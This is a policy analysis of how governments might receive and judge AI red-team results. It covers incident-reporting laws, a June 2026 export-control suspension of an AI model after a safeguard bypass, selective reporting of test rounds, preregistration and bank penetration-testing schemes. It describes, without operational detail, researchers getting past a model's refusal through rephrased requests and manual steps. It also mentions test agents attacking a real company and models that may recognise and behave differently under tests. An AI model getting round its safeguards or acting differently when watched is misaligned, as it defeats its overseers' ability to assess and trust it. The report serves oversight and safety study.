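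In Europe, the break-in appears to count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. However, the AI Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but it accounted for only a small share of the agents. OpenAI could argue that the rest fell outside the Act, and the AI Office could reply that an attack on a real company is more than a test.

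None of these incident rules cover the most common kind of bad result from red-teaming. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, but it would not have been a critical safety incident under the state laws or the FRONTIER bill because no weights leaked, no model escaped and nobody was harmed. A government would learn of such a finding only from its own testers, a European model report or a developer that chose to mention it.

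| Regime | Results | Access to the model | Incident reports | Publication | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Developer's choice | Voluntary, before and after release | No duty | No duty | None |
| Order 14409 | Developer's choice | Voluntary, up to 30 days before trusted partners | No duty | No duty | None |
| FRONTIER bill (not law) | Full risk assessments to the Commerce Department at release; summaries of internal-use risk every three months | Licensed private organisations, for very large developers | 72 hours; 24 if death or serious injury is imminent. Probably covers an escape during testing | Framework, release report, redacted audit | $1 million per violation per day for reporting failures |
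| California, SB 53 | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services | No duty | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Arguably omits an escape without injury | Framework and release report | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No general duty to hand over full results | No duty | 72 hours; 24 if death or serious injury is imminent. Same gap as California | Safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
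| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Model report to the AI Office, from signatories | AI Office can require it | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm. Unclear for unreleased models | Summary at most of the model report | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK AISI | Developer's choice | Voluntary, and after US testing if developers follow Washington's request | No duty | No duty | None |

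## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government acted on a red-team finding it had received outside all of these arrangements. Amazon's researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive phoned the Treasury Secretary about it. A day later the Commerce Department restricted the model so severely that Anthropic withdrew it. The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was.

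| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about the bypass |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
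| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general use |

### How the finding reached officials

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass, much as a security researcher would (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Under coordinated disclosure, Anthropic would then have had an agreed period to fix it. But on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding in a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it probably didn't think the concern was trivial, though it could have been wrong.

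A source gave Politico a different account of how this started, saying that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company remembered a call at 1 p.m. on 12 June that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

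Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such a letter is poorly suited to this case, because a customer who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the model's weights or code. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, but he applied the order to foreigners everywhere and did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

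### What Amazon's researchers had found

Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security, wrote at the time that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. Anthropic had given her a copy. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic does not pay her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers tried Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with flaws already listed in the CVE catalogue, and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one form of the request, but the researchers obtained repaired code and scripts for testing the repairs through other requests and several manual steps. She considers this ordinary defensive work, and the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders.

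On 12 June Anthropic similarly described the finding as a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Such code can also be a script for testing a repair. The hospital's testers checked the repaired booking page by repeating their attack, and a program that did this automatically would be both a test and a working attack.

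Anthropic also tried the report's tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and at least seven others. Anthropic has the most at stake, but anyone who has the report can repeat the comparison. The comparison is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers nothing new.

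The comparison is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because less capable models might well find flaws that are already public or that a researcher has planted. It would not have shown whether the technique also worked on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic describes no test on such harder targets, although it concludes that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

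### The administration's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, published the administration's version on 13 June in a post summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). According to Sacks, a highly credible partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. Politico reported that officials thought they had "proof" in Amazon's findings, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

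Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) gives two accounts of Anthropic's response. A source close to the company said it never refused to resolve the problem, while a source familiar with the administration's thinking recalled that its first answer was that "this is not a real issue". These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic did argue that the bypass was minor, and officials could easily have heard that as a refusal. The company could hardly have retrained and tested a classifier in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix or withdraw the model was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

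The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes a stronger argument for intervening. Anthropic itself had decided that the model without safeguards was too dangerous for the public, and if people can easily get past the safeguards, the public has that model anyway. An official similarly told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos, which would explain why UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April led to no such order.

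This argument depends on how much the bypass unlocked. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that, according to administration officials, Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Moussouris's description of Amazon's report does not support that claim. One of the other five companies may have found something worse, but Fox Business gives no details of their results. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

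Officials had other worries about these models. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use them, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos.

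On the day of Jassy's call, an exaggerated story also came out, claiming that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours during an exercise. *The Once and Future Fable 4* attributes the claim to a series of misunderstandings and says that some people inside the government got carried away by it. Amazon's finding would have looked more alarming to anyone who believed the story.

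Lutnick's order restricted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which fits these worries better than it fits the bypass. Partners were already using Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards didn't change what they could do.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the rules did not require them to.

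In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the order did not result from any systematic evaluation. Citing the Wall Street Journal, he writes that the officials Amazon alerted had taken no part in earlier safety testing. Sexton and Kessler could both be right if Kessler meant CAISI's general assessment of the model's abilities. Officials would have learned from that assessment how dangerous Fable 5 was without safeguards, but not how far Amazon's technique had got past them.

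### What changed before the models returned

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use it. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable 5 restricted, according to the letter as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 29 June the Pentagon and the NSA had still not approved Fable 5's return, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026).

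By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would only weaken the model for defenders, and she was partly right, since the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws, so the classifier does little to stop a determined user from getting Amazon's results. Its value is in stopping users from using the technique to reach Fable 5 capabilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

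CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", apparently meaning both sets. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his first letter. But the wording is Anthropic's, and the company does not say that CAISI confirmed the 99 percent figure. According to the Center for AI Safety, administration officials told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, so outsiders have little chance of checking.

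In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also promised to detect and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also announced more detailed commitments. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, with help from its own staff. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes.

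Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which of these changes had persuaded officials. The three promises in Lutnick's letter do not specify how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts again. Anthropic and its partners began drafting their severity scale to fill that gap.

### What officials needed to know

On 12 June officials had to decide whether to leave the model in use while somebody checked the finding, and five facts would have helped them decide.

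| Question | Position on 12 June | What a full pre-release report could have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Can another team reproduce the bypass? | Amazon had a written report, but Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" | Ready-made tasks and settings for a check, but nothing on this bypass |
| How much does it unlock? | Disputed | Which requests earlier testers had got through, and which ones Anthropic blocks only as a precaution |
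| What does it add to rival models? | Anthropic said nothing, while officials thought Mythos was in a class of its own | Older Claude models' scores on similar tasks, and rivals' scores if anyone had tested them |
| How long will a repair take? | Anthropic's side says it had 90 minutes to withdraw the models | How long earlier repairs took, and how many harmless requests they blocked |
| Has anyone used it to do harm? | Officials reportedly suspected a China-linked group, on unknown evidence | Nothing, because this depends on records of use after release |

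Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release, so an earlier report could not have described their result, but it could have given officials something to compare the result with. UK AISI had already got answers to single questions about software flaws within hours, and an official who knew that would not have been surprised when Amazon managed something similar. But that official might also have concluded that Anthropic should never have released the model, so a fuller report would not necessarily have prevented the order.

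The question about rival models was probably the quickest to settle. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had checked that GPT-5.5 could match what the report showed. CAISI could probably have used its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to repeat the comparison within a day or two. Finding out how much the technique unlocked on harder targets would have taken longer. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and its staff could have searched those records for signs of misuse.

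Officials could reasonably have wanted a pause in the meantime. If the hospital's testers reported a leak, its managers might take the booking page offline for the afternoon before they knew how bad it was. But the controls lasted 18 days, and security staff lost a tool they were using to find and repair flaws. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future. According to Moussouris, the signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of the harm the suspension did than of how minor the finding was.

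Earlier access would not have solved the main problem, because the government already had early access. According to Anthropic, US officials had joined the red-teaming of Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A source close to the company says it told them the release date several times and heard no objection. Other accounts from the company's side describe explicit approval. The finding then went to the Treasury, the White House and the Commerce Secretary. A fuller report sent to CAISI in May would have helped Bessent on 11 June only if somebody who understood it had been in the conversation.

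## What a regulator could and could not learn from red-team results

In June, officials had to judge a single finding with very little to compare it with. A regulator that routinely received red-team results would have more evidence. How much more would depend on what developers shared, from a one-line verdict to the chance to repeat the tests.

### Four levels of disclosure

Each level in this table includes everything in the rows above it.

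| What the developer hands over | Example for a safeguard test | Questions a regulator could then answer |
|---|---|---|
| A summary verdict | "No universal jailbreak found" | What has the developer concluded, and do its own rules then allow a release? |
| A full report with methods | The version attacked, the testers, their hours, the grading rules and the results | Do the tests support the verdict? Which threats did they cover? |
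| Complete records | Every round and transcript, including failed and abandoned tests | Did the developer pick its best results? Would another definition of success change them? |
| Access to rerun the tests | The model and its safeguards, with the tasks and test equipment | Do the results repeat? What happens with more time, better attackers or another threat? |

A verdict mainly helps a regulator hold a developer to its word. If a company had placed a model below its biological threshold and the model later helped somebody make a new weapon, the regulator could question the company about its dated statement. But a regulator who saw only the verdict could not tell Anthropic's hesitant verdict on Mythos 5 from a confident verdict on a much weaker model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns of a similar problem inside companies, where auditors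 with restricted access can assess what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works.

A full report lets a specialist check the developer's reasoning, although the developer still decides what goes into it. The system card for Fable 5 comes fairly close to a full report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. Under that standard, a company that cites low scores on easy tests as evidence of safety would have to say what scores would have indicated danger.

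Complete records would let the regulator grade the results again. It could apply each definition of a universal jailbreak to the near miss in Anthropic's classifier test. It could also look for cheating, or for signs that the model had detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's review of its cyber tests alone covered 141,006 runs, so the regulator would need AI systems to do most of the reading.

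Some records, such as a model's instructions for making a weapon, are too dangerous to copy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that researchers who withhold material list each item, explain why they withheld it, describe how someone could get access, and say when they will reconsider. With such a list, a regulator would at least know which records it had not seen.

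The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows the limits of studying records without access to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the three investigators could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They also could not query the main model involved, so they could read what the agents had written but could not change an instruction to see whether the agents would still have attacked.

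Regulators may not need the deepest access for every question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to audit models, and varied the auditors' access to a model's internals, number of queries and computing capacity. More queries and capacity helped more than access to the internals in measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had replaced a model's real answer with its answer to some other question. In detecting lies by four language models, access to one layer of the internals provided most of the benefit.

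The first two experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. If they do, a regulator could check a jailbreak rate with a customer's access and a large budget, but it would need to look inside the model if it suspected the company of supplying false answers.

Outside testers also need time to use their access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits. The lowest typically takes a few weeks and uses an ordinary programming interface. The next takes months, and its auditors interview staff, read internal documents and can remove the safeguards. UK AISI had only a few days with the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards, less time than the lowest level typically takes.

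### The case for compulsion

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) described a growing consensus among experts that developers should report safety information to trusted people in government and industry. A developer could accept this and still prefer to report voluntarily. The case for mandatory reporting depends on four further premises: that developers know things they don't publish, that a regulator could compare companies, that it could match their results with classified knowledge of threats, and that it could act on what it learned.

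There is good evidence for the first premise. Outsiders know why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only because an executive gave an interview. An OpenAI team had also seen test agents reach the internet well before the breach of Hugging Face. Voluntary promises can still let companies withhold results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, under which the company will "aim to share" relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This information "may include" evaluation results. The company would decide whether the risk was material, and could withhold the results even if it was.

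For models on public sale, a developer could argue with some justification that a legal duty to report red-team results would mostly add paperwork, because the developer already publishes long system cards and lets governments run their own tests. But a cancelled model usually has no system card, and neither does one that a company uses only internally. This gap supports a duty that applies whether or not the developer releases the model.

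No company sees its rivals' unpublished red-team results. A regulator that received them all might notice, for example, that three developers had tested for a certain biological threat and a fourth had not. Comparing the developers' attack success rates would be much harder, because those rates depend on each company's attacks and scoring rules as well as on its model.

An attack's success rate alone may also not show how informative the test is. Suppose an attack works 90 percent of the time on a badly protected model and 10 percent of the time on a well protected one. A failure is then nine times as likely with good protection as with bad (90 percent against 10). If a different attack works 90 percent of the time on the badly protected model and 85 percent of the time on the well protected one, a failure is only one and a half times as likely with good protection (15 percent against 10).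 *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses figures like these to show that a test's value depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. If two companies each reported a failed attack, one report could therefore be much stronger evidence of good protection than the other.

Complete records would remove some of these differences, because the regulator could grade every company's transcripts by the same rule. This could matter a lot, since *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the choice of scoring method can create or reverse an apparent result. But regrading can't correct for differences in the attackers' skill. The best comparison so far came from FAR.AI, which ran the same attacks on four companies' models without needing compulsory reports. A common test is therefore more useful than separate ones for ranking safeguards. Compulsory reports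 would be better for spreading warnings, for instance when one developer has patched a flaw that another's new model still has.

The third premise concerns secrets that only governments hold. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a terrorist group has obtained a pathogen but keeps failing to grow it. A model that is only slightly better than its predecessor at explaining cell culture would then be much more worrying than the developer could tell from its score, because the developer has no way to know about the group's problem.

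But officials can match a result with a threat only if somebody tested for that threat, and they may be unable to ask for a missing test without revealing the secret. A classified benchmark, such as the one President Trump ordered in June, avoids this problem, but the government needs access to the model to use it and can't rely on the developer's own results instead. The reports also have to reach people with the right clearance, which is unlikely if they go to a state emergency office. Intelligence can also flow to developers without compulsion. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes intelligence-sharing among the voluntary measures governments and developers could take to protect the developers' systems.

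The last premise is that a regulator could act on the results. Mitch and colleagues examined seven American schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a scheme needs an institution with authority and expertise, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance, and enforcement. Schemes in which one of these elements was weak worked less well. The study is about protecting developers from theft and sabotage, but the same elements would matter for red-teaming, and a duty to report results provides only part of one of them, verification.

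In the United States, CAISI has expertise but no power to delay a release, while the Commerce Department showed in June that it could stop one without an agreed standard for how serious a finding must be. More reports would not supply the missing power or standard. A regulator could still use them to warn other developers or ask for a retest without banning a release, and lawmakers could more easily write sensible requirements if they knew what tests usually find.

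Together, the premises make a decent case for compulsory sharing of complete records, plus some access. The case for compulsory summaries is much weaker, because a regulator that receives only verdicts can't check them, compare them or match them with a threat.

### One clean round in ten

Complete records matter because a developer can mislead a regulator by reporting only some of its results, even if everything it reports is true. Suppose 2 percent of a large collection of attacks get past a model's safeguards, and the developer tests 100 attacks picked at random in each round. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so roughly one round in eight will show no successful attacks.

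If the developer runs ten rounds of 100 attacks, the chance that every round has at least one success is about 0.87^10, or 24 percent. The chance of at least one round with no successes is therefore about 76 percent, so a developer that publishes only its best round can usually report that 100 attacks produced no successes.

Suppose the ten rounds produce 3, 1, 2, 0, 4, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2 successes. A regulator's conclusion depends on how many of these numbers it sees.

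| What the regulator sees | Result | Estimate of the true rate, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The clean round, presented as the only one | 0 of 100 | Below about 3 percent |
| The clean round, with a note that it was the best of ten | 0 of 100 | Below about 5 percent |
| All ten rounds | 20 of 1,000 | Between about 1.2 and 3.1 percent |

The estimate in the top row happens to be correct, since 2 percent is below 3, but the regulator would trust it too much. If the true rate were 3 percent, a single round would be clean about 5 percent of the time, which is the risk of error the regulator thinks it is accepting. But the best of ten rounds would be clean about 39 percent of the time.

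A developer can get the same effect by choosing when to stop. If 2 percent of attacks succeed, testers who continue until 100 attacks in a row fail will need only about 327 attacks on average. They can then report only the last 100.

A team can bias its results without acting in bad faith. When a round goes badly, the team may look for a fault in its equipment, find one and discard the round, but it is less likely to look for faults after a clean round. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists other choices that can produce a desired result, "intentionally or inadvertently", including the choice of model, the wording of prompts and the settings that control how randomly the model answers.

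A duty to report every round lets the regulator add the rounds together, so a lucky round can't make a model look safer than it is. If attacks succeed 2 percent of the time, the chance that 1,000 attacks all fail is about two in a billion.

Adding rounds together is unfair, however, if the developer repaired the safeguards between them. If the clean round came last, just after a repair, the nine earlier rounds tested a system that no longer exists, and the regulator should set them aside. But it should not conclude that the repair worked, since a round of 100 attacks would have been clean 13 percent of the time without it. To get that figure below 5 percent, the developer would need to run 149 attacks and have none succeed. The regulator therefore needs the date of every change to the safeguards as well as the results.

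### Registering a test beforehand

A duty to report every round works only if the regulator can tell when a round is missing. Registration helps, because the developer files a plan with the regulator or another trusted body before each test begins. The plan states the model version, where the attacks will come from, how many there will be, how graders will score them, what counts as failure and when testing will stop. Each plan gets a number. In the example, the regulator would find ten plans and one result, and would ask for the other nine results.

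Medical researchers register trials, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* describes the practice as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The study registered 29 aspects of its own analysis to show how it could work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to say whether they registered in advance how they would interpret the results, either publicly or with a credible third party, so that they can't change the standard later. A private filing seems better for dangerous subjects, because a public plan would reveal the test's contents to attackers and possibly to future models.

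Registration also separates predictions from after-the-fact explanations, a distinction that *Reproducibility* (2025) makes for AI research generally. With a registered plan, Anthropic could still have investigated Mythos 5's lower virology score, but the regulator would have seen which part of the conclusion came from the planned score and which from later judgement.

A plan also lets the regulator work out in advance how strong the evidence from a clean result would be. Kaur does this for a test of 520 prompts. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent, so it would be strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. But it is only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent. A regulator worried about harms that rare could reject a 520-prompt plan before anyone spent money on it.

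Much red-teaming doesn't fit a fixed plan, because experts often invent new attacks as they work. For this kind of work, the developer could register only the team, the model version and the available hours, then report on the campaign whatever the testers found. Fixed exams, jailbreak rates and retests are easier to plan in detail. *Reproducibility* notes that researchers generally recommend registration but that it can make projects longer, which is a problem when testers have only days before a launch.

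A developer could also cheat by testing privately and registering only the tests it expected to pass, which registration alone would not reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors samples of testing logs and records of how the company allocated its computing power. An unregistered test on a large model would probably appear in both.

### Gaps that complete records leave

A regulator can't learn about a threat nobody tested for, even from complete and honest records. It may notice the gap, much as a reader of the hospital's report can see which machines were on the exclude list. With access to the model, the regulator can test for that threat itself, for example by trying attacks in a language the developer ignored. Access doesn't help with a threat that neither the developer nor the regulator has thought of.

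The records also can't include an ability that the testers' methods were too weak to draw out. They would show how long the testers worked and with what tools, so a reader could suspect that the testers did too little but couldn't tell how much they had missed. Access to the model helps most with this problem, provided that the regulator has skilled staff and enough computing power. A government team that repeated the developer's test with the same effort would miss the same ability.

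A model that recognised the developer's tests could recognise the regulator's too, so the regulator could not establish from transcripts or ordinary access how the model behaves in use. Access to the model's internals would help somewhat but would not guarantee an answer. When Goyal and colleagues tried their lie detectors on kinds of lies left out of training, greater access to the model's internals did not always improve detection.

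Finally, people will change the system after the test. Developers and customers connect models to new tools and write software (often called a scaffold) that lets a model work through long tasks by itself. A model that could not complete an attack in May may manage it in September with a better scaffold. Testing before release can't cover tools that don't exist yet, so the regulator would need to keep its access and test again. For a model with published weights, the regulator could try what attackers are likely to do, such as retraining the model to stop refusing harmful requests, but it could not test every altered version.

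### What bank supervisors receive

Financial regulators have dealt with several of these problems for years. Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Despite its name, this is closer to a cyber red-team exercise than to the test of the hospital's website. The testers attack the live systems that a firm uses for its important work.

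Article 27 of the same European Union law, *Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT*, requires testers to have proven expertise, insurance against their own mistakes, and either certification or a formal code of conduct. A firm may use its own staff if the authority approves, but must hire outsiders for every third test. The largest banks must always use outsiders.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure. The authority approves the scope. A separate company then studies who might attack the bank and how, and the bank picks at least three scenarios. The testers turn these into a plan with defined targets, called flags, and the authority must approve the plan and any later change to it. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the authority's staff get weekly updates. At the bank, only a small control team knows about it.

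Afterwards the bank sends the authority a summary of the findings. It must cover the flags the testers captured and those they failed to capture, departures from the plan, any help the testers received and the root causes of successful attacks. A repair plan follows, naming the staff or departments responsible for each finding. This process is very close to registration, because the authority approved the plan and followed the work from week to week, so a bank could not run ten of these tests and submit only the cleanest.

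Britain has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* gives the average length of an assessment as 9 to 12 months, including about 14 weeks for penetration testing. Supervisors receive the threat study, the test report, an assessment of how well the bank detected and responded to the attack, and the repair plan. The bank has no right to vet the assessment of its detection and response before supervisors see it. Supervisors then follow the repairs, often for another 6 to 12 months. At a review meeting, the testers also give an opinion on what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. AI developers could easily add such a statement to their reports, which would help a regulator judge whether elicitation had been weak.

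Before a test report goes to bank supervisors, however, the bank or its testers have to remove personal details and technical evidence, such as server names and the commands the testers typed. The European Commission likewise lets the authorities ask for reports without sensitive information. Bank supervisors can do without complete records partly because they were involved throughout the test. A regulator that first hears of an AI test when the results arrive has more reason to ask for the full records.

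### Thirteen assessments and the same old weaknesses

Because supervisors see many banks, they can identify common faults. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) combines 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. The faults were mostly basic: unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets, staff accounts with too much access, badly tuned monitoring, and help desks that did not check who was calling.

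Such findings are useful to banks that have never had the test. The supervisors used to share them only with participating firms, according to the law firm Linklaters (2023). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first publication of a full report in *Cyber resilience good practice for firms*.

It is less clear that this knowledge has made banks safer. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as writing, more than a decade after CBEST began, that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. The published figures can't settle the question. They omit the number of tactics that failed, so the figure of 469 has the same weakness as a jailbreak count without the number of attempts. The group of banks may also change from one cycle to the next.

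British supervisors do not use CBEST to rank banks, and the Bank of England says that it "is not a pass/fail test". Under the EU's DORA rules, an authority attests that a test met the requirements so that other countries can accept the test, but the EU states that nobody should read this as an endorsement of the bank's security. An AI regulator would do well to copy that rule, since a developer would be tempted to advertise any official certificate as proof that its model was safe.

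Bank testing differs from AI red-teaming in several ways. The flags concern the bank's own systems, so a bank and its supervisor mostly avoid arguing about what counts as harm. Common faults in those systems have known remedies that any bank can apply. A similar report on AI developers could list the safeguards that had delayed attackers longest, but not a way to make a model refuse every dangerous request. A bank can also keep a test secret from its staff, but an AI tester has to show the test to the model.

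Timing may be the largest practical difference. A nine-month assessment of Fable 5 that began with its release in June 2026 would run until March 2027, but Anthropic has already released Fable 5.2. A regulator could instead examine the developer's testing and safeguards as a whole every few years, as supervisors do with a bank, because these change less than the models do from one release to the next. It would still need a much faster check for each new model, and the bank schemes offer no example of one.

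## How compulsory reporting would change the testing

The law requires banks to undergo threat-led penetration tests, and the authority approves the plan. But a law that only required AI developers to report their results would let them choose how thoroughly to test, and would give them new reasons to test less. Officials would also have to store, understand and act on the results.

### A record that plaintiffs could use

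Suppose the hospital had to send every penetration test report to the health ministry. The testers find ten flaws, and the hospital has repaired nine when a thief uses the tenth. The patients' lawyers now have a dated document showing that the managers knew about the flaw. If the hospital had never hired testers, the lawyers would have to argue that the managers should have known.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see the same problem for AI developers. Under American law, a developer may have to pay for physical harm or property damage if it was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Fear of such lawsuits could discourage companies from investigating their models' risks or writing them down. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, points to thousands of pending suits against social media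 companies, in which the plaintiffs allege that better precautions were available. A red-team report that described a safeguard the developer had decided not to build would be very useful in a case like that.

This danger exists even without a reporting duty, because a plaintiff's lawyer can usually demand a company's internal records. But the duty adds a formal, dated document, which makes it harder for executives to say they never heard of the problem.

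A developer could have fewer failures to report, without hiding any, by testing less. If 0.5 percent of attacks get past a model's safeguards, a test of 1,000 random attacks will produce about five successes, and the chance of none is below 1 percent. With 100 attacks, the chance of none is about 61 percent, so a developer that wanted a clean record could probably get one by testing a tenth as much. A rule requiring developers to report every round of testing would not prevent this, because a developer could run fewer attacks and still report every round.

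A company that had to report its results could also choose easier tests. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that companies have an incentive to make evaluations too easy, and that outside testers may do the same if companies prefer testers whose evaluations are easier. Companies could also soften the wording of their reports. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026) advises companies to be cautious when describing their commitment to best practices. That advice is about AI in general, but a lawyer reviewing a red-team report before it went to a regulator would probably be cautious in the same way.

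Companies have reasons besides lawsuits to hold results back from governments. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) lists leaks, lost trade secrets and damaged reputations, and adds that some findings might be illegal to possess. A tester who got a model to work out classified nuclear information could face criminal penalties for receiving or mishandling it, although nobody knows how courts would apply the relevant laws to AI.

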